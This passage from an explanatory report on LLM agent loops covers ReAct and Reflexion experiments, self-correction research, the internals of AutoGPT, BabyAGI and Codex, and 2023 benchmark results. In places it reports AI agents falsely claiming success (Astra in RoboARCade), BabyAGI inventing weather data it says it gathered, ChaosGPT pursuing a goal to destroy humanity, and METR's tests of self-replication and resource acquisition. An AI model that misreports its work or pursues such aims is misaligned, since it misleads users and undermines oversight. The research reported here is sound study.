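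| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by an irrelevant stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Both examples taken from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

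The three GPT models did better when the example's thoughts all came before its first action. This is evidence against alternating thoughts with actions, but not against writing thoughts, because the thoughts at the start still contain a plan. But the irrelevant phrase made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models, and GPT-4 did better with it, so the content of the thoughts cannot have been helping these models much.

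Claude Opus, which had the highest score with the standard prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30% when the phrase replaced the thoughts. It may have relied more on the content of its thoughts than the GPT models did. But it still reached 53.3% with examples that showed two failed actions and gave no advice about what to do next, so the irrelevant phrase may have distracted it rather than deprived it of useful guidance.

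The choice of examples had a much larger effect. Yao and colleagues had always used examples of the same type of task the model had to solve. When Verma and colleagues took both examples from another type, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although the tasks share most of their actions. Given examples of putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5 Instruct solved 9% of the tasks that required putting two objects somewhere, compared with 52% when the examples matched. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly copying a pattern from the prompt.

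That conclusion seems right for much of what these models did in ALFWorld. But it does not account for the gain that Yao and colleagues measured, since their acting-only prompt used the same matching examples and still scored 26 points lower. Verma and colleagues did not test an acting-only prompt, and their scores with standard ReAct were low. GPT-4 scored 23.3% in their tests, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4% for an older GPT-3 model on the same 134 games, using the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. Results that vary this much with the model and the prompt are a weak basis for any general claim about thoughts.

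Newer agents depend less on examples. Those in RoboARCade completed up to half of the subtasks with written instructions and no demonstration. A demonstration still helps, though. On five of the tasks, reading a record of one successful attempt raised Astra's average score from 53.5% to 73.0%.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Besides choosing the next action, a model can use an inner monologue to work out why an attempt failed. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) builds this into an agent loop that restarts the task after each failure. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it. If the score indicates failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The scaffold adds the reflection to the prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping only the last one to three. Shinn and colleagues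 call this "verbal reinforcement" because the text changes the agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, then went to look for a lamp, although the game had just listed a lamp on the same desk. At desk 2 it wrote that it had found the lamp, which was not there, and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

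The failure signal in this example carried almost no information. The lamp's position was already in the record, and the agent picked it out in its reflection for use in the next attempt. But the agent needed the signal to know that it should start again, since it had written while playing that it had found the lamp.

In ALFWorld, the signal came from a simple rule in the scaffold that made the agent reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent solved 130 of 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that restarted in the same way but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent only whether it was right.

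For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and the scaffold ran them. This feedback is only partly external. Running the tests shows whether the program passes them, but the model wrote the expected outputs, which can be wrong. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77.1%, slightly below the 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Programs that passed all of them were still wrong about 16% of the time on MBPP, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

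They then removed the tests and the reflections in turn, on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

This is the most direct comparison of thoughts with feedback in these studies. Only reflections and tests together improved the results. Reflections without tests made them worse, because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and went on editing it. With tests but no reflections, the agent could tell that something was wrong, but its repairs did not use the test results. The differences are small (eight points is four problems), so the pattern needs support from other experiments.

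Developers still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with ReAct and has an evaluator score every action. A score of zero triggers a reflection. Sharma and colleagues tested a related idea on robots. They let Astra write itself a page of instructions from a successful attempt, which raised its average score on the five tasks from 53.5% to 62.5%. Astra then revised the page using the graded results of its next attempts, and the score rose to 72.0%. On another task, Astra had failed all five attempts. With a page written from those failures, it succeeded 60% of the time, and with a revised page it succeeded in all five attempts.

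### Correcting errors without outside help

The Rust result raises the question of whether a model can improve an answer by rereading it. Huang, Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The "criticism" that AutoGPT asks a model to write about its own plans is one form of it. They found that models struggle to correct their reasoning without external feedback and that their answers sometimes get worse. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that performance in that study dropped on every benchmark.

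It may seem odd that a second look could do harm, but some simple arithmetic explains it. Suppose a model gets a share p of its first answers right. A round of revision repairs a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The new accuracy is

p + (1 − p)f − pb

Suppose a model gets a fraction p of its answers right at first, and revision fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers but breaks a fraction b of the right ones. Revision helps only if (1 − p)f is larger than pb. For a model that is right 80% of the time, f has to be more than four times b, and this ratio rises with accuracy because a better model has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix.

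If an outside check stops the scaffold as soon as an answer is correct, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments, then b is zero and further attempts cannot lower the score. Part of the improvement in such experiments therefore comes from being told which answers are already correct. This is useful when a real check exists, such as a good set of tests, but it is not available when the user does not know the answer either.

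Models may have more trouble finding errors than repairing them. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* describes another study in which leading models of the time could not reliably find mistakes, even in simple and unambiguous cases. That study suggests this is a main reason self-correction fails.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues separate the question of whether models can correct themselves using only their own abilities from whether outside information can improve the best possible first answer. Comparing revisions with the best possible first answer avoids a common exaggeration, because revision looks more effective when the first prompt was poor. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they concluded that no earlier work had shown successful self-correction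 using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) states the opposite view in its title.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same mistakes placed either in the user's text or in the model's own output. Models often corrected a mistake in the user's text but left it in their own, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. The blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

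These models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the errors. According to the paper, they rarely produced words that begin a correction because their training data contained few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Adding "Wait" after the faulty output made corrections more likely, and "But" and "However" also helped, though less. When their own output contained an error, several reasoning models most often began with such a word without having it added, which suggests that training can change the habit.

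The researchers in this test added "Wait" after output that they knew to be wrong, so the result is limited evidence for intrinsic self-correction, even though the word contains no information about the task. An agent in ordinary use lacks this information when deciding whether to add the word, and a prompt to reconsider can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models' performance dropped when a user challenged their answers. Such a challenge comes from outside the model but contains no information about whether the answer is right, so it can do the same damage as unprompted revision.

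If the blind spot depends on the model treating the text as its own, a fresh call could avoid it. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its work in a separate session, where the work is presented as input from someone else. The idea is plausible and easy to build into a scaffold, but the paper does not measure whether the blind spot disappears. A separate session also adds no new facts.

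The false claims of success in RoboARCade suggest that the best agents of 2026 still had trouble judging whether they had succeeded. A demonstration or an improved page of instructions raised Astra's scores but did not reduce its false claims. Astra falsely claimed success at the end of 12 of 50 attempts without this help, 12 with the demonstration and 13 with the improved page.

### What each part contributes

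External feedback gives an agent facts about the world, which it needs above all to decide whether to stop, retry or change course. Thoughts cannot replace that information, but they help the model use it. They help it keep track of the goal over many steps and can lead it to a different plan when it learns only that an action failed. A success signal may be enough for a simple retry, as it sometimes was in the kitchen. Thoughts matter more when the agent has to find out what went wrong or when the task has many parts.

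There is also some evidence that the text of a thought directly affects what the agent does. In one failed ALFWorld game, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and added hints to another. The agent then changed its behaviour and completed the task, without anyone editing its actions. This is a single case, though, and the hints gave the agent new information.

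How much thoughts and feedback help depends on how well the underlying model can use them. With Reflexion, StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, scored 26% on HumanEval, the same as without reflections. On WebShop, even a stronger agent showed no improvement after four rounds, because its reflections were not useful and it did not vary its searches enough for the task. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Training on 3,000 successful examples made it the best, and the 8-billion model then beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one. The smaller models could use ReAct's format once trained on it, but they could not learn it from a few examples in a prompt.

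A model can also receive useful feedback and fail to act on it. The planners in Huang and colleagues' robot study sometimes ignored the scene description and proposed actions with objects that were not there. In RoboARCade, after GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wrong approach to a subtask, it repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its next tries and recovered on 2%. Claude Fable 5.1 recovered on 26% using the same interface.

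## How does an AutoGPT-style script work?

AutoGPT is an open-source Python program that puts a language model in an agent loop and lets it work on almost any goal a user types in. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces it to Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas. Richards uploaded it to GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The program changed often in its first months. An early copy of the code is short enough to follow step by step.

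### The prompt

When the program first starts, it asks the user for the agent's name, its role and up to five goals. A user might name the agent Story-GPT, give it the role of writing stories, and set one goal, to write a short story about flowers. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a version in which GPT-4 fills in these details from a short request. When asked for a vegan chocolate recipe, it produced an agent named RecipeGPT with its own list of goals.

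The scaffold puts the name, role and goals at the top of the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every call to the model. After these come four lists whose wording is fixed in the Auto-GPT code.

| List | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Constraints | Short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so save important information to files; expect no help from the user; use only the listed commands |
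| Commands | About 20, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing and reading files, running a Python file, starting a helper agent, sending a tweet, doing nothing and declaring the task complete |
| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, GPT-3.5 helpers for simple tasks, file output |
| Performance evaluation | Review your actions, criticise your "big-picture behavior", reflect on past decisions, and use few steps because every command has a cost |

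The last list contains only four instructions for the model to monitor its own work. Despite the list's name, the script calculates no score. The list of commands has more practical effect because it also reflects what the user has permitted. The scaffold includes commands that control the computer directly in the prompt only if the user has allowed them.

The prompt ends with the format for the reply. The model has to answer in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, with these fields:

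```
{
  "thoughts": {"text", "reasoning", "plan", "criticism", "speak"},
  "command":  {"name", "args"}
}
```

"Speak" is a short summary for the user, and "args" holds the details of the command, such as the words to search for. The other thoughts resemble those in ReAct, with a plan and a self-criticism added. The command comes last, so the model can use the thoughts to choose it.

### One cycle

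In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
history = [];  memory = []
repeat:
    past = the 10 memories most similar to the last 9 messages
    prompt = system prompt + date + past + recent history + trigger
    reply = call_model(prompt)
    command, args = parse(reply)
    answer = "yes" if continuous_mode else ask_user(command)
    if answer is "no": stop
    if answer is a comment: result = the comment
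    else if command is "task_complete": stop
    else: result = run(command, args)
    add trigger, reply and result to history
    add reply and result to memory, with an embedding
```

The trigger is one fixed sentence, "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above". It comes at the end because, according to a comment in the code, the memories and old messages in the middle of the prompt can distract the model from its immediate job of choosing one command.

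After the call, the script has to turn the model's text into a command it can execute. Models sometimes write JSON with a missing bracket or an extra sentence, so the script tries several repairs before it extracts the command. The developer blog sudoapps found that GPT-3.5 mostly kept to the format but occasionally made things up.

The script then shows the command to the user and waits. The user can approve it, approve a set number of commands in advance, end the program or type a comment. A comment replaces the command's output, so the model reads it in the next prompt as the result of that step. In continuous mode, the script runs each command without waiting for approval, though the user can set a maximum number of cycles.

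To run a command, the script finds the function with that name in its own code and passes it the arguments. The output is added to the history as text. Failures also become text, as is easiest to see in a shorter rewrite of the loop by LangChain, an open-source library for building programs around language models. If the model invents a command, it gets a message that the command is unknown, with an instruction to check the list. If a tool crashes, the model gets the error message. The loop continues in both cases, so the model can try something else in the next cycle.

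The run ends when the model chooses the command "task_complete", the user stops it, or the script reaches its limit.

### Two cycles of a small goal

A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, works through the flower story. The poster did the script's job by hand, pasting the prompt into GPT-4 and supplying the results of the commands. The first two cycles went as follows.

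| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The goal | A list of rose colours and their meanings |
| Reasoning | The user probably wants an original and coherent story | Ideas have to come before an outline |
| Plan | Seven steps, from researching flowers to tweeting the finished story | The same steps without the research |
| Criticism | Avoid plagiarism and clichés | Avoid generating too many ideas |
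| Command | Search Google for types of flowers and their meanings | Start a helper named Idea Generator |

The plan is a to-do list that the model rewrites in every cycle, and the model correctly dropped the research step once the search results arrived. The plan also included a cover image and a tweet, although the user had asked only for a story. Both match commands in the prompt, so the model may have taken them from the list of available commands.

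The second command called a helper, which is a separate model call with its own prompt, to generate a story idea based on flowers and their meanings. The main model did not pass on the meanings it had just found, so the author added an argument for earlier results and ran the step again. This time the main model included the list, and the helper returned an idea about a woman who remembers her first love in a garden of white roses.

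A later step shows why it matters whether a result comes from running code or from a model's guess. The model had eight story ideas with ratings, and to pick the best it wrote a Python program and sent it to a command called "evaluate_code". According to the author, this amounted to asking a model to guess what the program would do. As posted, the program would not have run, because apostrophes in words such as "couple's" end its quoted text too early. A Python interpreter would have reported the error, but a model guessing the output might well have picked a story anyway. The author replaced the step with a command that lets the model state its choice directly.

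The author concluded that most of the helpers were unnecessary because the main model could make the same decisions. Removing them cut the number of model calls by about half. The author also doubted that "criticism" was needed but ran into problems without "reasoning". This was one person's informal test, with no measurements, but it fits the weak results for intrinsic self-correction.

### Memory and embeddings

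AutoGPT keeps two records of a run. The history lists the messages in order, and the scaffold includes as many of the latest ones as fit in the prompt. The memory stores every past step, and the scaffold searches it for entries related to the current step. This search is meant to recover useful results from messages that no longer fit.

The search uses embeddings. A separate model, trained for this purpose, turns each piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. The list has the same length however long the text is, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. AutoGPT used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each text. Willison (2023), in *Embeddings*, suggests thinking of these numbers as coordinates in a 1,536-dimensional space where related texts lie close together.

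A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine similarity is 1 when a and b point in the same direction. If every embedding has length 1, as those from OpenAI's model do, the dot product alone equals the cosine similarity. The Auto-GPT code uses the dot product, either for that reason or for simplicity.

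Suppose each embedding has only two numbers: (0.6, 0.8) for the current messages, (0.8, 0.6) for a stored step about roses, and (0.6, −0.8) for one about printer settings. The step about roses scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the one about printer settings scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.28, so the scaffold would put the step about roses into the prompt first.

Because the search compares meanings, it can find a text that shares no words with the query. Willison searched nearly 17,000 project descriptions for "sqlite backup tools" and got relevant results, and a description could match without containing the word "backup". But the most similar text isn't always the one the agent needs. An agent about to repeat a search needs the record of the earlier one, which may score lower than ten other records on the same subject.

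AutoGPT turns the last nine messages into an embedding and retrieves the ten stored steps closest to it. If the start of the prompt then exceeds 2,500 tokens, the script removes retrieved steps, starting with the least similar. It fills the remaining space with recent messages, leaving 1,000 tokens for the reply.

The early design wasted some of this space because both the memories and the history contain the model's replies and their results, so a recent step can appear in the prompt twice. In a short run, the most similar memories are often already in the history. The forum author completed a whole task without needing the memory search.

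The local version of the store also had a bug that erased its "long-term" memory each time the program started, because the program opened the saved file in a mode that empties it before reading it. Users could connect an outside database such as Pinecone instead. Grootendorst describes a different approach to memory, in which GPT-4 summarizes all past actions for the next prompt. Before the first action, the summary contains only "I was created".

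### What a run cost

Every cycle requires at least one paid call. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the cheapest version of GPT-4. For a run of 50 steps, each with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the cost was

50 × (4 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06) = 50 × $0.15 = $7.50

Input accounts for $6.00 of this, even though an input token costs half as much as an output token. With each prompt, the user pays again for the same rules, the same list of commands and much of the same history. The embeddings add very little, since 100,000 tokens cost one cent at the price Willison paid later that year.

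The sum applies only if the user chooses GPT-4. The early copy of the code sends its main calls to GPT-3.5, which was cheaper, but sudoapps got better results from GPT-4. Commands that call a model themselves, such as the helpers, cost extra.

A $7.50 run is affordable, but in continuous mode the total cost has no upper bound unless the user sets a limit. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of these programs, though he also thought the programs could become difficult to control.

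### BabyAGI

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI, which has a different design from AutoGPT. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for business ideas and tried to automate the whole process. He shared the result on Twitter on 28 March 2023, two days before Richards released AutoGPT, and then published a version of only 140 lines, 105 of them code. A friend came up with the name, and according to the BabyAGI documentation, Nakajima does not mean to imply that it is artificial general intelligence.

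AutoGPT has one prompt and leaves the plan to the model. BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks in the script and uses three prompts to work through it:

1. **Execution.** The script takes the first task from the list and asks the model to perform it, given the overall objective and some information about earlier tasks.
2. **Creation.** The script gives the model the result and the unfinished tasks, and asks for new tasks that do not overlap with them.
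3. **Prioritisation.** The script asks the model to put the list into a better order without removing anything.

The script stores each result with its embedding and starts again with the new first task. Each task needs three model calls, compared with one for a typical AutoGPT step.

In Nakajima's original script, "execution" meant only that the model wrote text. The script had no tools for searching the web or running programs, although other developers soon added some. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes the agent as able to "pretend to execute tasks". In the guide's sample run, the objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco, and the first task was to make a to-do list. For the second task, the model wrote that it had gathered data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. For the third, it wrote that it had checked the current weather and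 gave a range of 60 to 70 degrees.

The model had no access to weather data, so it must have invented both ranges. The second range did not match the first because LangChain's version retrieves only the names of earlier tasks for the execution prompt, not their results. The prompt therefore showed that the model had already gathered temperature data, but did not include the temperatures.

In the same run, the task list grew faster than the model completed tasks. After the model wrote the to-do list, five tasks remained. It completed one of them, and the list grew to nine, with additions such as researching historical weather patterns. The prioritisation prompt tells the model not to remove tasks, and LangChain's loop has no command for declaring the objective complete. The loop stopped after three rounds only because the user had set that limit. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4,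 Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which GPT-4 wrote as a description of Nakajima's first agent based on its code, had already warned of overload if the system created tasks faster than it completed them.

### The loops of 2025 and 2026

Most of the well-known agents since 2025 are coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They read and edit code and run commands in a folder on the user's computer. The basic cycle is still the one in AutoGPT. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version in detail. That version differs from AutoGPT's mostly in how each part of the cycle works.

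AutoGPT described its commands in ordinary text and relied on the model to reply with usable JSON. Developers now train models to request tools in a standard format. Codex sends a list of tools and the arguments each one accepts with each call to the model. OpenAI's servers return the model's tool request as an item separate from its reasoning and any message to the user. The arguments are still JSON, but the scaffold no longer has to find the command within the model's reasoning.

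When a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's description file, for example, the model may first request a shell command that prints the file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again.

AutoGPT required a plan and a self-criticism in every reply. Codex instead gives the model a tool for updating its plan when it needs to. The model reasons because it was trained to, rather than because the reply format has a required field for reasoning. The scaffold sends this reasoning back to the model in later calls, partly in encrypted form.

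AutoGPT assembled a new selection of memories and messages for every call. Codex normally keeps the entire record and adds new items at the end, so the prompt gets longer with each step. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation, a technique known as prompt caching. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each of the next 49 calls adds 1,000, the 50 prompts contain 1,475,000 tokens in total, but only 54,000 of them are new.

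Caching works only as long as the start of the prompt stays the same. So when the user switches to another folder in the middle of a conversation, Codex adds a message about the change instead of editing the earlier one. An early bug made Codex list some tools in a different order from call to call, which prevented cache reuse. Caching would have helped AutoGPT little, because its prompt put the current time and a new set of memories directly after the system prompt.

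Even a large context window eventually fills up, so an agent program has to compact, or shorten, its record of the conversation. In Codex, the user at first had to type a command that made the model summarise the conversation, and the summary replaced the old record. Codex now compacts automatically when the record passes a set length, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. AutoGPT left out the oldest messages and relied on the memory search to bring back any that mattered.

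AutoGPT's prompt told the model to save important information to files, and later coding agents rely on this much more. At the start of a session, Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file usually called CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads them from one usually called AGENTS.md. An agent can also keep a list of finished and unfinished work in the project folder. These notes remain available after compaction and after the session ends, and the user can read and correct them.

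Retrieval has changed in a similar way. AutoGPT's script searched its memory before every call after the first, whether or not the model needed it. Willison found two retrieval tools in Anthropic's Claude chat app, one that searches past conversations and one that fetches recent ones. The model decides when to use them and what to search for.

AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command unless the user turned this off. Codex can run its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. The prompt specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask for approval. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere need their own safeguards.

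Codex has no "task_complete" command like AutoGPT's, so its loop continues as long as the model requests tools and ends when the model writes a message to the user instead. That message can report that the work is done or ask a question. AutoGPT discouraged such questions with its rule against seeking help from the user.

Some developers add another loop around the whole agent. The best-known version is "Ralph", which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described in 2025 and named after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form it is a single line of code:

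```
repeat forever: start a new coding agent with the text of PROMPT.md
```

The prompt typically contains instructions to read the project's notes, choose one unfinished task, complete and test it, update the notes and stop. The outer loop then starts a new agent with the same prompt and an empty history. Unlike compaction, this discards the conversation, so old mistakes and dead ends no longer take up space in the context window. However, a new agent has no record of a failed approach unless an earlier one wrote it down. Like BabyAGI, Ralph gives each task a fresh call, but its agents change real files, so each new agent can inspect what the earlier ones did.

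### What the script does and what the model does

The three designs divide the work differently.

| Function | AutoGPT | BabyAGI (original) | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the goal into tasks | Model, in every reply | Model, when the script asks for new tasks | Model, as needed |
| Choosing the next step | Model | Script, from a list the model has ordered | Model |
| Acting | Script runs the command | Model only writes text | Script or server runs the tool |
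| Selecting what to keep in the prompt | Script, by recency and similarity | Script, by similarity | Script keeps everything until compaction |
| Limiting what the agent may do | Script and user | Not needed without tools | Script and user |
| Deciding when to stop | Model, user or a limit | User or a limit | Model or user |

The script keeps the record and carries out the commands, but the model makes nearly all the judgements. AutoGPT's code contains nothing about flowers, stories or research, and it would run sensible and pointless commands in the same way. BabyAGI's script controls more of the procedure, but its fixed sequence of prompts could not distinguish a real weather report from an invented one.

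None of these loops checks by itself whether the agent has reached the goal. When AutoGPT's model chooses "task_complete" or Codex's model writes its final message, the script treats the work as finished. A coding agent can get better evidence by running a project's tests, but in the basic loop the model chooses whether to run them, unless the user or developer requires it.

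## What did the scripts of 2023 achieve, and where did they fail?

AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub soon after its release, and by mid-April 2023 people were making big predictions about it. Researchers did not test the program carefully until later in the year.

### The expectations of April 2023

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, thought it very likely that loops would dramatically raise the "effective intelligence" of the models inside them. He argued that a loop adds abilities people rely on when they think, such as keeping to a goal, reflecting on progress and remembering earlier steps. He admitted that the existing scripts were limited and made many errors, but their creators had written them in a few days, so he expected improvements to come easily too. He predicted that within a year the internet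 would be full of bots thinking things up and doing them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought AutoGPT had so far accomplished almost nothing. The favourable reports he found, such as those about market research, mostly described things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do. He expected the scripts to remain severely limited in the short term. He thought the successful agents would be less general and less autonomous than AutoGPT, keep to tasks with clear steps that such systems were known to handle, and work much better with the next generation of models. He considered the scripts' tendency to get stuck in loops easy to fix. He also predicted that by the end of 2023 someone would have released an agent on the internet with no way to shut it down.

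Much of the press coverage was about ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that a user had told to destroy humanity. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. Herd thought it was too stupid to get very far, but it frightened him because he expected each better model or script to make it more capable.

### One loop with four models

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, put four models into AutoGPT's loop and tested them on two of the benchmarks from the ReAct study, the simulated shop WebShop and the household game ALFWorld. They gave AutoGPT the task as its goal and each possible action as a command. Instructions alone worked poorly, so they also included one to three examples of how to use the commands in the prompt.

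For comparison, they ran smaller models that other researchers had trained to imitate successful behaviour on each benchmark.

| Agent | WebShop, 50 instructions | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Trained imitation model | 22.7% | 30.6% |

In ALFWorld, GPT-4 succeeded more than six times as often as GPT-3.5 in the same loop. GPT-4 also solved 65 games to the imitation model's 41, despite a limit of 35 steps per game compared with the imitation model's 50. Vicuna, an openly available model, could not produce replies in the required format, so the script had no command to run.

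The WebShop results are less certain. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 instructions because GPT-4 was expensive, and they ran each of these versions of AutoGPT once. GPT-4's lead over the imitation model was less than one purchase.

They concluded that AutoGPT had proved its potential for practical use. That seems generous for the shopping task. GPT-4 bought something in 34 of the 50 cases, and only 12 of those purchases met all the requirements. Claude bought something in 48 cases and got seven right. GPT-4 did better than Claude partly because it bought nothing when it had not found a suitable product.

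Claude and GPT-3.5 had particular trouble with instructions that left out a step. An agent told to heat a mug and put it on the countertop, for example, has to work out how to heat it. Yang and colleagues suspected that complete example games would have helped. This is plausible, since the older PaLM model had reached 71% in ALFWorld with ReAct and matching examples, well above GPT-4's score here.

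They also added advice to the loop. Before each decision, the script showed the model one or more actions that the imitation model recommended and asked it to use its own judgement. In WebShop, one suggestion raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 30%, and five suggestions raised it to 32%. In one case the imitation model suggested going back to the search page, although the results already included a suitable hair towel for $4.99. GPT-4 wrote in its "criticism" field that going back was unnecessary, and opened the product's page.

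An addition to the loop that helped a strong model could make a weaker one perform worse. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at telling good advice from bad. In ALFWorld, where the imitation model often repeatedly recommended the same useless action, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%, while GPT-4's rose slightly, to 51.5%. In WebShop, random suggestions halved GPT-3.5's success rate.

These experiments compare models but cannot measure what the loop itself adds. A single call to GPT-4 cannot play ALFWorld, because the player has to see the result of each move.

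### AutoGPT against GPT-4 alone

Question answering allows a more direct comparison, because a model can attempt an answer without a loop. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept for people but take several steps to answer. Each has one short correct answer. An easy one asks how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. Level 1 questions generally need no more than five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of either.

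One of the study's six authors worked at AutoGPT, so it was not the work of outsiders unfamiliar with the program.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 14 seconds |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
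| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

Mialon and colleagues found that AutoGPT scored higher than GPT-4 without plugins at Level 1 but answered only one of 245 questions correctly at Level 2. Over all three levels, it got about 22 questions right, compared with about 20 for GPT-4 and 32 for GPT-4 Turbo. They call AutoGPT's results disappointing at Level 2 and "even Level 1" compared with GPT-4 without plugins, but their figures support only the claim about Level 2.

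GPT-4 without tools did better than AutoGPT on the questions that needed more steps, even though AutoGPT could search the web and GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. AutoGPT was also slower than the people who answered the same questions.

GPT-4 did much better with plugins, add-ons for tasks such as browsing or running code. But a person chose the plugins for each question, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues therefore treat the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen plugins. They suggest that AutoGPT's prompt or its settings for calling GPT-4 may have lowered its score, but they did not test this.

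### Four agents on real computers

In August 2023, METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, reported a test of agents on more practical work. METR wanted to know whether an AI system could acquire money and computing power, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without help. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents and gave each one 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than doing these things.

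The agents ran in the same kind of loop as AutoGPT, though they were not copies of it, and they could write down thoughts before acting. Three agents used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. The simplest could only reason and run shell commands, while the others could also browse the web and hand subtasks to helpers. Human overseers checked risky actions and overrode refusals, but they generally did not help with the tasks.

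The agents completed their task in nine of the 48 runs and partly completed it in three more. All four found a password stored on a computer. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a language model on a rented server.

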